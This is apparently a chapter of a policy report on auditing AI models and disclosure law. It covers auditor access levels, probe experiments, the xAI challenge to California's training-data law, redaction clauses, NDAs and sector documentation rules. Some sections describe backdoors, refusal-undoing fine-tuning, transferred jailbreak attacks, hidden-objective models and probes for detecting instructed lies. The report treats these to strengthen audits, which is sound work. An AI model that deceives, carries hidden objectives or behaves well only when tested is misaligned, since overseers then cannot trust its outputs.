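The advisory from the American agencies recommends that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. An auditor that sends thousands of systematic queries from a new account could look like a copier, and altered answers would ruin its results without the auditor knowing. Testing through an account that the developer has agreed to exempt is safer, though the developer then knows which answers go to the auditor.

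### The case against relying on outputs

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside evaluators of the leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, received black-box access and little documentation. Google had defended that kind of testing in 2021, during work on the AI Act. It told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify performance than access to source code, such as "input/output auditing". Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

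Their main objection is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Queries can show that a failure exists, but they can't rule one out without further assumptions. Evaluators have to guess which inputs matter, so they tend to miss backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour) and other failures that ordinary test questions don't provoke. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing that calculation on an open model and then trying the result on the closed ones.

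Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of activations with a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. A black-box tester can only compare answers and look for flattery. If a tester with access to the activations could show that they contain no trace of whether the user is liberal or conservative, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers in this way. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for examining activations are imperfect.

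Auditors who can fine-tune a model can check for harmful abilities that its refusals hide. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse without removing the harmful ability, and a small number of new training examples can undo the refusals. The results can matter even when a developer's customers can't alter the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) found that the success of some attacks that alter a model's weights or activations correlated with the success of held-out attacks through ordinary inputs. Tampering can therefore give some warning of harmful prompts that nobody has invented yet.

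Records can reveal problems that auditors would not easily find by querying a model or examining its weights. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used open training sets that found previously unnoticed hateful, sexual and child-abuse material.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It stresses that such access works on any type of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. It does not settle which audits need deeper access.

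An auditing game from 2025 gives some direct evidence that deeper access helps auditors. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to the ordinary interface did not. Because the successful team had both, the comparison doesn't show which of the two a developer would need to share. Goyal and colleagues also cite work by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that used its outputs.

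### Measuring what access is worth

In a paper published on 25 November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how much audits improve as access increases. Along with access, they varied data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts, and compute, which they represented by the size of the auditor's own program.

In the researchers' experiments, the auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained for a single audit task. The probe receives whatever its level of access allows and outputs a verdict. The researchers trained probes for many combinations of access, data and probe size, ran each combination 64 times and scored the probes on cases held back from training. They then drew curves connecting combinations with equal scores.

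The curves show whether an auditor can substitute one resource for another. Extra queries can substitute for deep access if shallow access with many queries scores the same as deep access with few. If no number of extra queries raises the score to that level, the auditor needs deep access to reach it.

**Fairness gaps.** In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which can be at most 1. The researchers built 1,650 small models with varying gaps and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

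The gap between two groups is a difference between their average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, though the estimate is subject to sampling error. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of a simple comparison of two rates can be as large as 0.10, and reducing that maximum to 0.01 takes 5,000 queries per group.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, also relates an auditor's access to the amount of work an audit takes. With black-box access to a real population, the number of fresh samples needed grows in proportion to 1/*g*², where *g* is the margin the audit must resolve. If the auditor can instead control the random choices of a program that generates the test cases, the number of calls to that program grows only in proportion to 1/*g*. Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.01 requires 10,000 samples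 in the first case and 100 calls in the second.

**Falsified responses.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, and the researchers used the probe to detect the substitutions. They scored the probe by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies. Here it measures how well the probe ranks false responses above honest ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

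Across 1,500 small models, probes that received only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. A "yes" alone doesn't show which input produced it. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had deeper access.

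Outputs show how a system behaves in practice, as Cen and Alur point out, but only if the developer passes on the real ones. Deeper access has a similar weakness, because the developer also supplies the activations. In the experiment, the false responses came with genuine activations from the wrong input. The researchers expect activations to be harder to forge than an answer alone, but they did not test a developer that invents them. Once a model is on sale, an auditor can check more easily by buying access as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers with those the developer supplied.

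The third task, detecting lies, used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training transcripts, a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

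| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues report three of these average AUROC scores, and the fourth follows from their finding that the extra transcripts added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers. Access to a single hidden layer with 100 transcripts gave a slightly higher score than 3,000 transcripts without one. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

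The averages don't show how much the benefit of full access varied between models. Probes using only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only one of the four models for which more transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers. A rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

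The results were much worse when the researchers tried the same probes on kinds of lie they had not trained on, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With the most transcripts and full access, the mean AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts often made these scores slightly worse, and extra access did the same for some kinds of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of an instruction to deceive, which other lies may not contain. A real auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to what this method would achieve today.

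Most of a lie detector's flags can be wrong even if its AUROC is high. Suppose a model lies in one reply out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of lies but also flags 5% of honest replies. Only about 2% of its flags would be right, for the same reason that most of the sepsis alerts were wrong.

### When more queries can replace internals

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. That is sensible, but their numbers come from tests too narrow to base a rule on. The models in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, and commercial language models are vastly larger. The third task used realistic models, but its transcripts came from benchmarks with known answers. An auditor of a closed model would first have to establish which replies were lies. The contour charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test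 data, which somewhat overstates the results.

The probes were also passive, whereas a human investigator can ask follow-up questions and change tactics after a strange answer. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, so a better black-box method might narrow the gap. The experiments tested no access beyond activations, so they do not measure the value of fine-tuning or records.

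Charnock and colleagues doubt that different aspects of access can substitute for one another. They argue that some backdoors are very hard to find from outputs, even for an evaluator with the full training data. But they accept that richer information or deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. The two papers can be reconciled. In the fairness task, more of one aspect of access could make up for less of another because the outputs contained the answer. This was not possible at the lowest level of access in the falsification task, because a bare prediction did not contain the answer.

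Charnock and colleagues would base the level of access mainly on how dangerous the model might be. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box access for large jumps in ability, and white-box access for step-changes or when the decision to release depends on the result. They think developers could provide grey-box access now. Their approach suits their subject, dangerous capabilities, but a deployer with a narrower concern would do better to start from the question it wants answered.

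Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model leaves more errors in discharge letters for one group of patients than for another. The developer can reasonably refuse access to the model's internals and offer more queries instead, if it offers enough of them. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many queries, so raising the usual limit from a hundred queries to two hundred would achieve little. The evaluator also needs the version of the model that the hospital will use, with the same safeguards, and a way to confirm that the answers are genuine.

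The offer would reveal little that the developer wants to keep secret. A known evaluator who sends 10,000 queries under contract collects less than a thousandth as many exchanges as the 16 million that Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese companies. Processing the queries costs money, but the developer can calculate that cost in advance, unlike the cost of a leak.

More queries are a poor substitute for deeper access when the concern is a rare trigger or a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, or when the developer may be dishonest. Even then, the evaluator may not need the weights. In the lie experiments, one hidden layer gave most of the benefit for three of the four models, and a developer could run the evaluator's probe on its own servers and return only the scores. If the evaluator does not trust the developer to run the right program, it may help to use a secure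 enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

Querying the model or inspecting its internals does little to answer some of the hospital's other questions, such as which failures the developer's testers found and fixed before release. The developer has to look up those answers in its records.

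## Public disclosure laws and their trade-secret exceptions

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that can require developers to publish some information they would not disclose voluntarily. Each legislature had to decide how to treat information that a developer claims is a trade secret. California's training-data law has no trade-secret exception, but it requires only a summary. Its catastrophic-risk law requires more disclosure but lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

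### California's training-data law

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which the governor signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if Californians can use the systems. The developer must post on its own website a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) sets out the 12 topics a summary has to address, which come to this:

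- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
- the types of data and the number of data points, for which ranges will do if a dataset keeps changing;
- whether the data include copyrighted or other protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- any cleaning or processing;
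- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

The law covers free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022. It exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies. There is no exemption for small companies or open weights, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

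A deployer can also fall under the law, because "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, for instance by fine-tuning it. The statute does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a discharge-letter program that only doctors use may not need a summary. The general-purpose model it is built on does need one if Californians can use that model directly.

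OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all posted summaries of their training data, none of them very detailed. OpenAI has one summary for its systems, which Popular AI describes as sorting the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also lists broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as high-level and general, particularly OpenAI's.

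It is unclear whether that is enough. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. When Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026, the Attorney General had not issued guidance or brought a case.

### xAI's property claim

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted its summary the next day. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the state enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win.

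xAI's first claim relied on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, were trade secrets. It gave the example that many developers might collect court documents from the courts' own websites, but one that also thought to collect them from the Government Publishing Office might train a better model. A rival that learned of this source could collect the same documents.

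American courts recognise per se and regulatory takings. In a per se taking, the government appropriates property outright, as when it seizes land for a road. xAI argued that forced publication of a trade secret is a per se taking, since the owner's right consists of excluding other people. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) knows of nobody who has won a per se claim over trade secrets. Regulatory takings claims are more common. In these cases, the court weighs the economic harm to the owner, the character and public purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner had a reasonable expectation, backed by investment, that the information would stay protected.

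The leading case on that expectation is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had to give the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data to register its pesticides, and Congress changed the confidentiality rules for that data twice. The Supreme Court asked what confidentiality Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch.

| When Monsanto handed over the data | What the pesticide law then provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
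|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | A promise of secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Notice that the agency could disclose health and safety data | No |

When it submitted the most recent data, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell its products. The Court didn't block the law even for the data from 1972 to 1978, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. xAI argued that the court should stop enforcement because California offers no such compensation.

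xAI had no express promise like the one Monsanto received. It relied on the general protection that state and federal law give trade secrets, and in Monsanto a general federal law against officials leaking secrets was not enough. A later case helps xAI more. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that the court inferred the expectation from a long tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. Hattingh doubts that AI developers can point to a similar tradition, because summaries of training data are new and California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware.

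If courts follow Monsanto, xAI has a better claim for the data behind Grok-1, its first model, than for data it collected after the governor signed AB 2013. xAI began developing models in spring 2023 and released Grok-1 that November, before a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024. A company can avoid the disclosure duty for a future model by keeping it out of California, but it no longer has that option for a model it released in 2023.

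All this assumes that a summary would reveal a secret. Hattingh notes that a developer can say it filters its data without revealing a new filtering method. Whether a summary reveals a secret depends on how much detail it must include. A rival could gain a lot from the name of an unusual source, but gains nothing from the phrase "publicly available internet data".

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had pleaded its case in a "generalized, abstract" way (order quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). According to PPC Land, the company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI also conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Buccafusco and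 colleagues describe the problem of proving a secret without revealing it, but courts can take such evidence under seal, so xAI could probably have been more specific without disclosing the details to its rivals.

### Compelled speech and vagueness

xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The outcome depends heavily on which of three tests applies.

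| Test | What California has to show |
|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny (the *Central Hudson* test) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test | The law requires only factual, uncontroversial statements about a product or service, for a legitimate reason and without undue burden |

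xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It argued that the law dictates the content of its speech and that the exemptions for security and aviation favour some viewpoints over others. It also contended that California wanted to influence what models say by exposing "biased" data. Bernal found that this language came from a labour federation's advocacy and not from the statute or any legislator. He treated the summaries as probable commercial speech, because they help people decide whether to use a product, and applied intermediate scrutiny.

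xAI came closest to winning on that test. The company argued that consumers care how a model performs and have no use for technical facts about its data. PPC Land reports that Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but had too little evidence to decide whether the law goes further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its speech claim, but an injunction requires that success be likely.

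xAI's point about performance has some force for deployers. A hospital would rather have test results for patients like its own than a list of data sources. But xAI is an awkward company to make the argument, since it came joint last in the 2025 transparency index.

xAI's third claim was that the law is too vague to obey. The law doesn't define "dataset", and xAI argued that a developer cannot know whether a high-level summary means "100 words or 100 pages". Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent trouble, and found too little evidence in the record to decide the claim in xAI's favour. So far the vagueness seems to have suited developers, who have chosen to write short summaries, closer to 100 words than to 100 pages.

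### The appeal

xAI took the refusal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief in May it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI still hadn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. In its September reply, according to Popular AI, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect.

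Several groups filed briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit writing for a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label and argues for the lenient *Zauderer* test. Its brief discusses business customers more than the rest of the debate does, including financial advisers who owe duties to their clients and purchasing managers in regulated industries who need to know whether an AI product exposes them to liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), also favours a relaxed test for laws that give users accurate information about commercial products.

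The ingredient label is a good comparison for the speech claim because courts have long accepted such labels. It is a weaker comparison for the property claim because the tobacco companies won their case over a list of ingredients.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The law's list of topics is open-ended, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision as of 28 November, the latest date Popular AI gives. The duty to publish remains in force, and the district court has paused its proceedings. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so xAI could lose it and still win the case later with better evidence.

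Sokhansanj warns that if courts accepted xAI's theory of the First Amendment, the theory would cast doubt on other AI transparency laws and on ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment.

### Laws that let developers redact

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to developers of the most capable models, and the largest of these developers must publish the framework they use to test for and manage such risks.

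Under SB 53, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It also sends some reports to officials in confidence, as a later section describes.

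The New York bill, as drafted, had a similar duty to explain redactions. It also let the state's Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security ask for the unredacted framework. New York later agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to California's, so anyone relying on that power should check the final wording.

Hattingh's 2025 article on the state bills as drafted describes two separate problems with such clauses. One is that a legitimate redaction can hide the risk. If a developer invents a very efficient safety test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea, the developer may lawfully remove the whole description. Readers then can't judge whether the test is any good. Checking the trade-secret claim more closely wouldn't help, because the claim is true.

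The other problem is unfounded redaction. The definition of a trade secret is so broad that a company can nearly always argue for a redaction, even if its real reason is that the passage is embarrassing. The bills set no standard for justifying a redaction. An official who could request the full text had no duty to do so and no stated power to act on it. Bills in Michigan and Illinois required a yearly outside audit, but Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to argue about trade secret law. An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least report whether the redactions look reasonable, as the research group METR has done.

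Hattingh proposes a remedy for each problem. Even when a secret is legitimate, a developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, though it could still redact on security grounds. To address doubtful claims, the developer would send its redactions and reasons to the Attorney General, who could challenge them after hearing from the company. The first remedy has a precedent in California's Public Resources Code, which already exempts some health and safety data from trade secrecy. The second has one in federal rules on hazardous chemicals, which let a member of the public petition for a review of a company's trade-secret claim.

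Under Monsanto, states also have a reason to act early. A law that always lets developers redact trade secrets may create the expectation of secrecy they would need for a later takings claim. A state that wants the option of requiring more disclosure in ten years should probably say now that safety information may lose its protection.

Redaction clauses make a property claim much harder to bring, since the developer does not have to publish the secret. They give less protection against a First Amendment claim, because the developer must still publish everything else. A broad First Amendment win for xAI could therefore threaten SB 53 and RAISE, even though neither law requires developers to publish trade secrets.

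A marked redaction is more useful to a deployer than an unmarked omission, because it shows that the information exists and the deployer can ask for it under an NDA. But developers largely decide what goes into the framework, and a company that writes it vaguely has nothing to redact, so deployers see no sign that information is missing.

### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. According to its preamble, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, and regulators should take account of trade secrets. The European Commission published a standard form for the summary in July 2025 and gained the power to enforce the requirement in August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

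The form addresses much of xAI's complaint about vagueness because it specifies what a developer has to report. The developer must name the large public datasets it used and describe its licensed, user and synthetic data. If it collected web pages itself, it must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can give a shorter list. This is more specific than anything in the California summaries described above, and a hospital could use it to check whether a particular health forum was among the main sources.

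The form requires much less detail about size. One of its bands for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. Neither a rival nor a customer can infer much from that. The different treatment makes sense if the aim is to help copyright holders, who care whether their website is listed and not how large the whole collection was.

### What a deployer can learn from a summary

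A hospital won't learn from a developer's training-data summary what failures testers found, how strong the safeguards are or which patients were in any test, because AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose those things. It may learn a little about updates, because a developer must post a summary before releasing a substantial modification, including one made by retraining. A new summary is a good reason for the hospital to rerun its own test cases.

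Data collection dates can also help. A model may not know about a drug that regulators approved after collection ended. But a start date of around 2018 for all of a company's systems doesn't show when collection ended. Information about copyrighted or personal material in the data is more useful for judging legal risk than accuracy, so it matters more to a company that publishes the model's output than to a hospital ward.

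Secrecy about training data can conceal benchmark contamination, as several researchers have told the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The coarse summary required by California's AB 2013 does little to reveal contamination, because the law doesn't require developers to report the measured overlap between their training data and benchmarks.

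In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that more detail of the same kind would not fix the problem. A list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why the developer put it there. Orr's example is the web crawler, the program that collects pages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers find pages or which they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Developers make many of these decisions ad hoc, and Orr argues that documentation written afterwards makes them look like an orderly process in which nobody had a choice.

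Suppose a developer removed pat
ient forums from its training data because the language was crude. The model might then misread the way some patients describe their symptoms. If the developer's summary mentioned only "filtering for quality", a hospital using the model would have no reason to test for the problem.

Orr wants to know about the decisions that developers have the best claim to keep secret. Hattingh thinks California's law is fairly safe from a takings claim because a high-level summary leaves out the specific methods of selecting and filtering data. Sokhansanj adds that if the Attorney General accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show any loss from complying. A law that made developers publish their reasons for choosing each source would lose that defence.

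California can't let the summaries be too vague, though. To survive intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that they help people choose between products, and a summary that could describe almost any large model hardly does. So the state must require enough detail to pass that test, but not so much that it takes a trade secret. Summaries could probably meet both requirements by giving, for instance, dates for each model, the main languages and the largest web domains, but current ones don't seem to include much detail of this kind.

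Orr's objection is strongest if the public is the only possible audience. A hospital can ask about the patients' forums under an NDA.

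## Documentation given to deployers under contract and confidentiality

A disclosure law has to suit every possible reader, including the developer's competitors, while a contract only has to suit the companies that sign it. A contract can therefore cover facts that no developer would publish on its website. For example, a hospital could learn under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that the developer dropped patient forums from its training data, without competitors finding out. How much the hospital learns depends on the wording of the NDA and on how much the developer wants the sale.

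### What an NDA allows

The deployer usually sends the developer a list of questions before the purchase. The developer asks the deployer to sign an NDA and then releases documents, often through an online portal that records who opened them.

An NDA normally limits use of the documents to a stated purpose, such as evaluating a possible purchase. After the purchase, the hospital will want the same documents to design its own tests and investigate mistakes, which a clause limited to evaluation doesn't cover. The clause should also mention deployment and monitoring.

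Sharing the documents with others causes more trouble. The usual clause lets the recipient show them to employees and advisers who need them and accept the same duty of confidence. A hospital that wants help from an outside evaluator should make sure the clause covers evaluators. If the hospital gets the model through a software company, that company's own NDA with the developer may forbid it to pass the documents on. The developer can then sign a separate NDA with the hospital, or let the software company share the documents with customers on the same terms.

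Many NDAs also require the recipient to return or destroy the documents when talks end or when the developer asks. A hospital that no longer has them can't compare the developer's promises with the model's later performance, or prove what the developer told it. It should negotiate the right to keep a copy.

NDAs almost always forbid publication of the developer's documents. A hospital should check whether the definition of confidential information also includes its own test results. If it does, the hospital couldn't warn other hospitals about an error it had found. American law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But a model can confuse two drugs without anyone breaking the law, so a hospital needs a separate exception in the NDA for patient safety.

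Even a short document shared under a confidentiality agreement can save a deployer a lot of work. If the developer's records show that the model sometimes confuses two particular drugs, a hospital using the model can write a few hundred test letters about those drugs. Without that information, it might have to check 30,000 ordinary letters to find the problem.

### Security reports as a model

Software companies already give customers a lot of confidential evidence, mostly about security. The standard American document is the SOC 2 report, which follows rules set by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. The company describes its system and its controls, such as how it removes a former employee's access. An independent accounting firm then tests those controls against set criteria, which always include security and can include others the company chooses, such as availability or privacy.

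A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. It lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, meaning cases where a control failed. Companies usually show the report only to customers and serious prospects who have signed an NDA. For the public, they can commission a SOC 3 report, which gives the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results.

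A small clinic can read the same SOC 2 report as a large bank, because one audit serves every customer. The report also comes from an outside auditor rather than the seller. But the seller chooses and pays the auditor and decides which systems the audit covers. A SOC 2 report also doesn't cover the quality of a model's answers, so a developer with a clean report could still have a model that confuses one drug with another. A similar report for AI models would need standard tests of their behaviour, and the field is far from agreeing on them.

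### What European law gives companies that build on a model

European Union law requires some of this disclosure. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The Act calls these companies downstream providers and uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses the finished system. In the discharge-letter example, the software company is the downstream provider and the hospital is the deployer, so this article gives the hospital no right to the documentation.

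As Steptoe (2024) explains, the documentation must enable downstream providers to gain a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must contain at least the items in Annex XII. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, a voluntary code, commits the developers that sign it to keep this documentation up to date. Its *Model Documentation Form* labels each item as intended for downstream providers, national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Developers should give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request, but the authorities have to request theirs.

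| Subject | What downstream providers receive | What only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, versions, release dates and any earlier model it is based on | Evidence that the model is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Design | General architecture, types of input and output with maximum sizes, and which of eight size bands the model is in | Key design choices and the assumptions behind them; the exact number of parameters (AI Office only) |
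| Access | Ways to obtain the model, the type of licence and any extra assets, such as code | A link to the licence and the level of access each channel gives |
| Use | Acceptable-use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable types of system, and the tools, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Training data | Types of data, broad sources (such as web crawling or user data) and a general description of cleaning and processing | How the developer obtained and selected the data, their amount, subjects, regions and languages, and checks for unsuitable sources and bias |
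| Training process | Nothing | The main steps and the reasons for them, with time, computing power and energy |

The form has no field for test results, known failures or safeguards, which a hospital most needs to know about, so it is more useful for connecting the model than for judging its risks. Even the useful fields are brief, with a recommended 20 words on architecture and 300 on how the developer processed its data, though 300 words would be enough to mention the patient forums. Oddly, only the authorities receive the main subjects and languages of the data, which would clearly be useful to a hospital in Portugal and of little use to a rival. The public training summary may fill some of that gap.

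The Act's general standard is higher than the minimum set by the form, though. A developer could fill in every field and still leave the software company with a poor understanding of the model's limitations. Developers that sign the Code also promise to give downstream providers further information they need for that understanding, normally within 14 days of a request. A software company could use this promise to ask for error rates. The developer can still protect its trade secrets, so it may require an NDA and withhold some details.

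The Open Data Institute objects that the Code doesn't require developers to publish the documentation. This is a practical problem for deployers. A hospital, for example, could read a published form directly instead of relying on its software company to pass it on.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have the duty under Article 53, but neither has committed to meeting it in the way the Code sets out.

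### Banks and vendor models

American banks have much longer experience with models they can't fully inspect, such as credit scores from outside vendors. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. According to a summary by GARP (2015), an association of risk managers, banks were to require vendors to provide test results and development evidence explaining the model's components, design and intended use. Banks were also to monitor the model against their own outcomes. A bank that couldn't see the code might have to rely more on comparison with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes.

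Banks are large customers, and this guidance gave them their supervisors' backing. Even so, the consultancy RiskSpan lists vague or incomplete vendor documents among common problems, often "in the name of protecting IP".

In April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, accepts that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology because they are proprietary. It still describes it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing the model's output with real results. But it no longer advises banks to require evidence from the vendor. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for vendor models as "streamlined".

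The new guidance is weaker in other ways. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, and that it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the old guidance, a bank could tell a reluctant vendor that its examiners expected to see the documents. That argument is now much less persuasive, although supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

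The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks therefore have federal advice on checking a vendor's credit-scoring model, but for a vendor's chatbot the agencies tell them only to use their general risk management to decide how to check it. In April the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July the consultancy CRA (2026) still described that request as planned.

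### The label on health software

For almost two years, American hospitals have had something closer to a right to documentation. A federal rule, HTI-1, has required federally certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them by subject: the tool's maker and funder, its intended purposes and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the developer's plans for maintaining it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these facts to a nutrition label.

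These facts are much closer to what a hospital needs than those in the European form. The rule took effect in January 2025, too late for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, but a clear account of the validation could have warned hospitals that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes.

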